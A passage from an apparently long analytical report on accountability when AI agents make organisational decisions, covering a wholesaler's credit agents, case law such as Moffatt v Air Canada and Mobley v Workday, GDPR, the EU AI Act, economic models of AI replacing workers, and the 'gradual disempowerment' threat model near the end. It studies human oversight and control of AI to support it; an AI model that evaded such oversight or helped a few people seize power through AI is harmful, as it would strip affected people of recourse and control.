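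Some disagreements about responsibility come from how people define it, and a log can't settle those. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the agent that pulled the wrong file is responsible for the refused order, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because its job was to catch such mistakes and the order could still have been saved at that point. Both would be reading the log correctly, but they differ over who should have acted, which is closer to a question of fault than of cause.

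Responsibility is also hard to trace when either of two mistakes would have caused the same outcome. Suppose the payments agent and the identity agent work at the same time, each raises a false alarm, and either alarm is enough to refuse the order. Correcting only one alarm would not prevent the refusal, so a simple test that corrects one mistake at a time would find neither agent responsible. Zhang and colleagues' rule avoids this by also correcting everything that comes later, but it then assigns responsibility to whichever agent happens to appear first in the log.

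Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failures. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept only the cases where the error made the run fail, so they know the cause. But each failure has a single error that was enough to cause it, and a real refusal may result from several small ones.

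The log also starts too late to record the meeting where somebody decided that matching by name was good enough, or the budget that left one manager with 200 cases. These may well be the causes the wholesaler most needs to change.

### What to settle in advance

Since the wholesaler can't count on finding the answer afterwards, it should settle four things before the agents handle their first order.

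- One named person owns credit decisions and has a deputy. The shopkeeper can reach her, and she has to explain a refusal, whether or not she was at fault.
- The agents have limits on refusals as well as approvals. For example, they may not refuse an order above £10,000 until a person has compared the company number on the file with the one on the order.
- For every decision, the record shows who could have stopped it, how long they had, and whether anyone told them about it.
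- A refused shop can appeal to somebody who did not approve the refusal, can open the original records, and can reverse the decision within two working days.

Appeals also help the wholesaler estimate how many good shops it refuses. If one in ten wrongly refused shops appeals, three successful appeals in a month suggest about thirty wrong refusals.

With these arrangements, the refused order would have been a minor problem. The shopkeeper would have appealed, the reviewer would have noticed the wrong company number within minutes, and the goods would have left two days late. The owner would have explained what happened, and the wholesaler would have paid for the delay. The wholesaler could then have taken its time working out who allowed matching by name, because the shop would not have been waiting for the answer.

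### An owner in more than name

The first item on the list, a named owner, is the easiest to fake. If the wholesaler names its credit manager as the owner of all 2,000 daily decisions and gives her an hour a day for the job, she has 1.8 seconds per decision and can't sensibly answer for each one. She could still answer for the process if she chose the thresholds, read a sample of refusals and could switch the agents off.

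But she would be accountable only in a thin sense if the vendor set the thresholds, the sales director decided how many staff she had, and only the IT department could stop the agents. She could still write to the shopkeeper, and the firm could still dismiss her, but dismissing her would achieve nothing because her successor would have the same hour and the same lack of control. She would also have both of Thompson's excuses, since she didn't know about the mistake and could not have prevented it. The wholesaler would have made her a crumple zone, appointed in advance to take the blame for a system she didn't control.

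Medsker and Virmani argue that any reviewer needs information and time, and that the system itself must also enforce her refusal. A policy document is not enough, because an agent may be able to act against it.

The wholesaler can test this by asking the owner, without warning, to halt all refusals and timing how long she takes. The agents decide about four orders a minute over an eight-hour day, so if she needs 45 minutes to find someone in IT who can stop them, they will decide nearly 190 more orders first. The wholesaler should also check what happened the last time she tried to change a threshold or hold an order, including whether the sales director overruled her.

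If she fails the drill, the firm can give her control of the switch and enough time to use it. Otherwise, it should name whoever already controls the thresholds, the staffing and the switch. That person is probably a director and may be much less willing to sign.

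## What the law requires of the organisation

The wholesaler can choose which director signs for its credit agents, but the law determines whether a shop that was refused credit may sue. Most of the rules courts would apply are older than AI agents and treat a decision as the organisation's own whether or not any one person made it. A smaller, newer group of rules requires a person to take part. Some of these ensure that someone with the information, time and power to decide otherwise makes a real choice, while a firm can satisfy others with little more than a signature.

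### Whose decision it is

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The chatbot said that a passenger could book at full price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it as a small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that it was just part of the website, for which the airline was responsible, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

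The ruling has limited reach. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision and that Air Canada never explained its argument. Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The ruling gives firms a reason to test their chatbots, but it doesn't require a person to review any customer's question.

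Some legal claims depend on what somebody knew, which is hard to establish when a program made the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a currency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the side that gained from the trades knew that the other side had made a mistake. The majority looked at what the gaining side's programmer knew, found that he had not known of any mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that the agent followed.

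English criminal law had a similar difficulty with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because the prosecution could not prove the crime against anyone senior enough for their guilt to count as the company's. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 comes closer than most laws to dealing directly with a bad decision that many people made together. Under the Act, a jury can convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the failure, but no single one of them has to be guilty.

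### Whether the software supplier is liable too

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers. US discrimination laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley claimed that Workday was such an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss that claim.

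According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. He applied for one job at 12:55 in the morning and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no recruiter had read his application. Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software that applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way". She also gave the example of a supplier that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier counted as an agent. Golden (2024) quotes her warning that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could gut the discrimination laws.

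This theory is weakest on control, because in law an agent normally acts under the control of the person it acts for, and employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right of control is enough even if nobody uses it, and employers can switch features off, override a result or end the contract. Workday's statement to ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" helps Chang's argument. But if recruiters make the decisions, they haven't delegated them to the software. The case may therefore depend on how often recruiters opened the applications that the software ranked low.

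The Workday case is still far from a verdict. In 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims that the tools disadvantage a group, whatever the intention. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to sue together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*.

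More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse the wider class actions that the plaintiffs want. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday has also argued that the federal age law protects only employees, not applicants, from unintentional discrimination. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive, and it could end the age claim if it prevailed here.

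Lin will hear the November motions on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated, or that Workday was in fact anyone's agent. A complete win for Mobley would let rejected applicants sue Workday, the company able to change the software, as well as the employer, but it would not require employers to have a person read applications.

### No blaming the machine

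Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute would have barred Air Canada's argument. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

An injured person still has to prove a case under AB 316, which doesn't by itself make anyone liable. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and GovBuddy's *AB 316* shows that the defendant can also argue that others were at fault. If a Californian wholesaler's AI agents refused a shop because they had opened the wrong company's file, the wholesaler couldn't blame the agents. It could still claim that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the supplier was at fault. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore remains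 for mistakes that were unforeseeable. The law doesn't require a person to make or sign the decision, because it governs only which defences a defendant may raise afterwards.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

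Only living people have this right. A shopkeeper who trades in his own name may have it, but a shop run as a limited company does not, even if it places identical orders.

Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a firm can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having a person sign them off. Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight. Courts have applied a similar test. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

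The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court assigned responsibility according to real authority rather than formal authority.

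The ruling didn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so a lender whose staff often depart from the score probably falls outside the rule. A record of overrides is therefore useful evidence in court as well as a check on the reviewers.

In a second case, from February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

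Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer than most rules to ensuring that a person makes a real choice, because a token reviewer doesn't count. But under its contract exception, a machine can make the decision, and a person has to review it only if someone complains afterwards.

Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22, replacing it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. A firm may now make most significant decisions about people entirely by machine, provided it tells them and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision is exempt from these duties only if a person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so the test for a real reviewer still applies, although firms need such a reviewer less often.

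In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU's text. It would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal, which is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026.

### Dismissal by software in California

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers. (National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January 2027, which is the date for a companion law on layoffs.) An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must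 have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

The employer must also give the employee a written notice stating that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact about it. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

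SB 947 is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in October 2025, which he called "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and it protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 would therefore not have helped Mobley, who was never an employee.

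If the law had applied in August 2026, Andon Labs could have argued that it did not rely primarily on Luna, because its own staff had raised the matter. If a court disagreed, someone would have had to check the shift records. These would have confirmed the lateness, but not whether dismissal was fair after Luna had excused it every time.

The duty to corroborate is better than a signature because the reviewer has to look at evidence. In a National Law Review example, software flags an employee as chronically absent, and the reviewer finds from her file that she was on protected leave. But the reviewer may use the same data as the system, and then the review won't expose mistakes in that data. The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer could avoid the duty by claiming that the software was only one factor among several.

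California's privacy regulations define human involvement more strictly. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law face new duties when they use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including lending and hiring. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who approves a score without opening the file would fail this test even if she had full authority to refuse.

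### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system and the people who oversee it. Its human oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that firms use to hire, promote or dismiss workers and those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. A system that only does a narrow preparatory task can fall outside this category, unless it profiles people. Like the GDPR, the Act doesn't cover credit for limited companies, so neither law would require a human to review the £50,000 order from an incorporated shop.

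Article 14 requires whoever develops the system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

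None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

Once the duties apply, they will ensure that a person can intervene, but they won't require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also sets no minimum time for a review. A wholesaler could train its credit manager, give her a stop button and still send her 200 cases in four hours. A regulator might say that she lacked the "necessary support", which would be a sensible reading given how readily reviewers defer to machines.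 But until a regulator or court adopts that reading, a firm can't be sure how much time it has to give her.

### What a board can hand over

Company law takes the older approach of putting a person at the top and giving that person duties. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, every director must be a human being. German stock corporations have the same rule for their management boards. In Britain one company can be a director of another, but at least one director must be human. Software isn't a legal person in any of these places, so it can't be a director, and a system like the one with a vote at Samruk-Kazyna could only advise.

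A board can still delegate a great deal of work. Directors have never approved individual credit orders, and nothing in company law stops them from letting agents do so within limits. But they can't delegate the duty to supervise. In 1999, after a single trader's losses had destroyed Barings Bank, an English court held that directors may delegate powers but must still oversee their use. Delaware's courts similarly expect directors to try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring the company's main risks, and to respond to its warnings.

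Courts have also examined how a board reached its decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the sale price was well above the market price. A board that approved a merger on a model's recommendation, without asking about the model, would be in a similar position. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its staff or carefully chosen experts. A program is not an expert in this sense, although a finance director who has tested its figures and presents them might be.

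These rules are meant to ensure that someone makes a real choice, but the penalties for breaking them are weak. The year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware began letting companies exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies have done so.

### A company run by software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that software could run a company with no people in it. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules by agreement. Somebody forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions. The founder gives the LLC money and then withdraws, and the agreement provides for the company to continue without members. The program never becomes a legal person, but the LLC already is one, so the LLC can own property,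 sign contracts and sue on the program's instructions.

Lynn LoPucki took up the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming because a company of this kind could commit crimes with no owner or manager to punish. He doubted that lawmakers would prevent this, because American states compete for company registrations, and a company barred by one could register in another.

Matthew Scherer replied in the same year that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislatures meant an LLC to be without members only briefly and by accident, such as when a sole owner dies, and under many state laws the company dissolves if nobody replaces the member within a set time, often 90 days. A founder might avoid this by having two LLCs own each other, but a judge could well reject such an obvious workaround. In practice, banks also have to identify the people behind a business account, and somebody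 has to answer the tax authority's letters. No court appears to have ruled on such a company, so Bayern's reading of the statutes is not settled law.

The dispute matters less than it seems, because a founder who wants software to run a company does not need to leave it. She can stay as the only member, agree to follow the program and never look at what it does. This is lawful in most of the United States today, and it means that a company can have a legal owner but may have nobody who makes its decisions.

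In Britain the same founder would have to appoint a human director, who since November 2025 has had to prove their identity to the companies register. A director who signed whatever the program produced would break the duty to exercise independent judgement. Anyone who controlled the program's instructions might count as a "shadow director", a person whose directions the real directors habitually follow. But directors owe their duties to the company, so if the founder is content and the director follows the program, nobody is likely to enforce those duties until the company fails and a liquidator examines its records.

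## Whether organisations will still need people

An organisation can need people for several reasons, and some of those reasons could remain after another has disappeared. For example, if a British company's only human director signs whatever a program produces, the company would make the same decisions without her, but it still needs her to satisfy the law.

| Why the wholesaler may need people | What would end the need |
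|---|---|
| To produce the result | Agents handle all 2,000 daily orders as well as staff could, for less money |
| To set its aims | The directors accept whatever balance between bad debts and lost customers a program has inferred |
| To satisfy the law | Legislators drop the rules that require a person |
| To keep power answerable | Whoever controls the agents can carry out a plan without help from anyone who might refuse or report it |

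Employees help keep people in power answerable, a role that is easy to overlook because it isn't in anyone's job description. An executive who wants to cheat customers usually needs employees to help, and some will refuse, as many of the human agents did in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. Economists have mostly asked the narrower question of whether firms will need people to produce the result.

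### Why a team of people can beat a better AI

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which firms of people, firms of AI copies and mixed firms compete. (All three work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that the paper is not a company forecast.) In their main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The product needs both skills, so the overall score of a person or a team is

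2/(1/a + 1/b),

where a and b are the average scores for coding and writing. This formula penalises a weakness heavily. A coder alone scores only 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks and scores 5.

Suppose an AI scores 4 at both tasks. It beats every person in the example by more than two to one, but a firm of its copies still scores only 4, because the copies all have the same weaknesses. If the copies cost as much as people and cooperate equally well, the human team does better. A test that compares the AI with one person at a time would not show this.

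The human team has this advantage only if the AI is a single type. A firm that combined a model brilliant at coding with another brilliant at writing would get the same benefit. Real models seem less varied than that, judging by how often they make the same mistakes, but developers could train them to specialise.

A firm's best size depends on how well its members coordinate. Adding people lets them divide the work more finely, but it also gives each of them more colleagues to keep up with. In the example, output per member is highest when the number of members is

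1.75/(1 − c) − 1,

where c is their average coordination ability and is below 1. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, which gives a best size of six. A c of 0.9 would give about 16, and 0.95 would give 34. Better task skills raise output at every size but leave the best size unchanged.

The formula also explains why a firm might keep someone who is bad at all the tasks. The example includes two coordinators, who score 1 at both coding and writing but have a c of 0.97. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, in units where running an AI copy costs 1. When she joins three coders and three writers, the team's total output rises from about 83 to 91, and she earns 2.41.

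### When AI coordinates better than people

If c is above 1, there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per member. A single huge AI firm can then undercut every smaller one, if the market is big enough to buy what it makes. Doubling an already large firm cuts output per member by roughly 3.5% when c is 0.95 and raises it by about as much when c is 1.05.

Imas and colleagues consider four kinds of AI in an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, with one very large market and one small one.

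| The AI's abilities | Best size of an AI firm | Where people work |
|---|---|---|
| About average for a person, at both tasks and coordination | About 7 copies | All fourteen have jobs in the large market |
| Better than anyone at tasks, average at coordination | About 7 copies | Coders and writers serve the small market, and coordinators work with AI in the large one |
| Moderate at tasks, with c above 1 | As large as the market allows | All the coders and writers have jobs in the small market, but some coordinators have none |
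| Better than anyone at tasks, with c above 1 | As large as the market allows | Coders and writers serve the small market, and coordinators have no jobs |

People can keep their jobs and still lose a lot of pay. Even average AI lowers the price of what everyone makes, which cuts a coder's or writer's pay from 4.15 to 2.90 and a coordinator's from 2.41 to 1.30. With AI that is better than anyone at tasks, a coder or writer earns 0.39 and a coordinator 0.48. They keep their jobs partly because, in this example, they will work for as little as a quarter of what an AI copy costs. The last row describes AI that has only just passed the threshold, and Imas and colleagues make no claim about jobs if AI keeps improving.

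To show how people lose their jobs, the paper then assumes that nobody will work for less than a copy costs. In one case, people and AI work in the same firm, and the AI's task score rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm gradually replaces its coders and writers, and the last of them leaves when the score reaches about 3.3. In the other case, the AI scores 4 and its coordination improves. When c is 0.80, each copy in an AI firm produces about 12.2, while each person in a balanced human team produces 13.8. When c reaches about 0.85, the copies produce as much as the people, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

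The change is gradual when a mixture of people and AI beats either alone, because the firm can adjust the mixture a little at a time. It is sudden when mixing makes things worse, because people then work in separate firms, which all become uncompetitive together. The sudden loss came well before c reached 1. A firm could therefore see no change in employment for years while AI improved, and wrongly take this as a sign that its staff were safe. Real firms have different costs and loyal customers, so they wouldn't all fail at once.

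Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that these are scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts. They invented the scores, the 1.75 and the coordination abilities to illustrate the mechanism. They also expect that regulation, competition among AI suppliers and limited capacity will prevent a single giant firm from emerging in practice.

Ord (2026) estimates that, with current AI, doubling the number of agents raises output by about 39–60%, which corresponds to a c of 0.48–0.68. This estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Start-ups built around AI have also been found to employ 25% fewer people than similar firms. This could be because AI is good at tasks but poor at coordination, or because investors have told founders to hire less.

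### The task that remains

People might also stay because a machine can do most of a job but not all of it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs where the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one bad task ruins the result. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

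Suppose the wholesaler's credit manager checks accounts, talks to shopkeepers and sets terms. She divides her day equally among the three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it. Her output is the product of the three qualities, 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. A machine can take over any of the tasks at a fixed quality, and she then divides her day among the rest.

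| Machine's quality | Output with one task automated | With two | With all three | What the manager adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| 1.1 | 0.275 | 1.210 | 1.331 | 0 |

A machine with a quality of 0.2 is worse than the manager at every task, since she achieves 0.33 on each. The firm still gains by giving the machine one task, because the manager can use the extra time to do the other two better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Because of it, a firm can't judge whether to automate a task by looking at that task alone. They conclude that the usual indices of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this.

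The last column shows the most the firm could gain by keeping her. It triples as the machine improves from 0.2 to 0.5, so her pay could rise even though she does fewer tasks. It then falls, and reaches zero once the machine does the last task better than she can, even if she spends the whole day on it.

Organisations also tend to automate tasks in groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches this conclusion by a different route: automating a step is worth more if AI can also do the adjacent steps, because each hand-over between AI and a person has a cost. *Workflows and Automation* adds that people may keep doing a task a machine could do if it helps them with another. The credit manager might go on reading accounts herself because that is how she learns what terms to offer. Automating the first few tasks in such a group may therefore achieve very little, while automating the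 rest may achieve much more.

How many people a firm needs also depends on how much more work it can find. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If that 10% takes as long per case as before, the same staff can handle ten times as many cases. A law firm might find clients for some of this extra work, or give each client more attention. The wholesaler can't find ten times as many shops, so it would probably still have people do the task but lose most of its current staff.

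### Once machines can do every essential task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. (He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) The amount of any kind of work the economy gets done is then

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the computing power, and α is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of labour.

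He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises sharply. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work. If only people did some bottleneck task, their limited number would hold back the rest of the economy, so it would eventually be worth using any amount of computing to do it. Machines therefore end up doing some of every bottleneck task, though they may leave some supplementary work to people. He suggests that bottlenecks may include energy, logistics and decision-making, and gives hospitality, crafts and judging court cases as examples of supplementary work.

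In Restrepo's model, people can still find work, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to replace them with computing. If replacing the credit manager takes £30,000 of computing a year, that is the most she can earn, however rich everyone else becomes. Suppose wages make up £60 of every £100 of income today. If wages doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would make up £120 of £10,000, or 1.2%. Labour's share eventually falls towards zero in the model, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

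This conflicts less with the bottleneck argument than it seems to. Gans and Goldfarb's claim that labour income can rise concerns partial automation (the middle rows of the credit manager's table), while Restrepo describes what happens after the bottom row. The Marginal Revolution blog post *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took Gans and Goldfarb's paper as a sign that labour's share is unlikely to collapse. That is reasonable as long as machines can't do some essential task, but it doesn't answer Restrepo's argument, which assumes that they can do them all.

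The assumption is open to doubt. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people will keep part of some essential physical work if the limit on computing power is too low to replace everyone who does it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that people watch sport because the athletes are human, so no amount of computing can replace them. They also cite an estimate that, for some computer vision tasks, people would remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But a credit decision is neither physical work nor something people pay to watch, so these exceptions give little reason to think the credit manager will still be needed.

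The end state may also be far away. Restrepo puts the world's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, replacing eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the 2023 total. The true requirement could be much lower, because a program can do some tasks, such as checking an invoice, with far less computing than a brain performs.

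The path there depends on which resource is scarce. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can afford to, and wages adjust smoothly. If computing is plentiful but firms lack a method for automating the work, a breakthrough can remove a whole group's advantage at once.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still be no poorer than before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues note that materials such as rare earths could still limit growth. They also doubt that workers would be better off than today, when machines already do part of the work, because wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

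### What the AI laboratories report

The companies that develop AI should be among the first to find out whether they can do without people, because much of their work is programming and they have early access to the best models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. In OpenAI's figures from the same month, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

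The two numbers measure different things and can both be true, because an agent can lead a project and still need a person to rescue it. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the tasks that failed. If agents completed 60 tasks out of 100 and needed help with 31 of those, they would have completed only 29 without help.

Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Both also sell AI agents, so they have a reason to make the agents look capable, although OpenAI's figure isn't especially flattering. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but part of it could come from staff choosing to hand over more work, or from raters applying "leads" more loosely.

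Neither figure concerns who sets the aims. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, and people at a company could keep doing so even if agents led all the work. It is less clear whether those people would have real authority. A research director who picks from a list of projects that agents wrote, using results that only agents have checked, is in much the same position as the credit manager with 200 cases to clear.

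### How institutions could stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from single organisations to whole societies. Their argument, which doesn't require any AI to be hostile or seek power, goes roughly as follows.

1. AI becomes cheaper, faster or better than people at most work, including decisions, and competition pushes organisations to use it.
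2. Firms and governments have served people partly because they depended on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that dependence ends, so does the pressure.
3. The deliberate controls that remain, such as votes, ownership and consumer choice, weaken too, because people rely on AI to understand what is going on and because those with money can influence politics and culture.
4. Each loss makes the others more likely, until people can no longer reverse the process.

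Competition is probably too weak in some businesses for the argument to hold. Suppose the wholesaler employs 21 people to review every order, and a rival employs two to review only the doubtful ones. If each reviewer costs £40,000 a year and both firms handle 500,000 orders a year, the extra reviewers cost the wholesaler about £1.50 an order. The average order is worth £2,900, so few shops would switch suppliers over that. The pressure is much stronger where a few seconds' delay loses the sale, or where a reviewer makes the decision worse.

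Law can also protect human review from competition. If every wholesaler has to employ reviewers, keeping them puts none at a disadvantage, except against rivals in countries without the rule. But current rules often require only that a person can intervene, or that one sits on the board. Under competitive pressure, companies could keep those people in their posts but leave them no time to think.

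Oil states offer a partial precedent for the claim that institutions stop serving people once they stop depending on them. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth goes with less democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive without this kind of dependence, at least for decades. Oil is a mild test, however, because even the richest oil state needs people to serve as police, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI could remove that need as well.

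Ownership looks like a stronger safeguard. If people own the firms and the AI does what its owners want, the owners can tell it to serve them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in a 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI follow its designers' intentions, and he worried more that a few people would use AI to seize power. An owner with a capable and loyal AI would be better informed than most shareholders are now.

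The objection is convincing for people who own a lot, but someone with no shares and no wage has nothing to instruct. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income from the gains or treating computing as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Both depend on a government that still answers to people without property, which is in doubt. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners' wealth could turn into overwhelming political power. If it did, some people would still be in control, but most would not, and for them the result might look much like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

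Consumer choice has a similar weakness. A firm that ignores its customers loses them, whoever or whatever makes its decisions, and people can keep buying as long as they have some income. But firms follow spending, and if wages fell to 1.2% of income, most spending would come from elsewhere. People may also leave their shopping to AI agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that these agents will sometimes buy the wrong thing, because people can't specify all their preferences. If the errors are independent, unbiased and spread across many small buyers, they cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. If the errors are correlated, because most agents favour the same marketplace or a seller learns to manipulate them, prices across the whole market start to reflect those errors.

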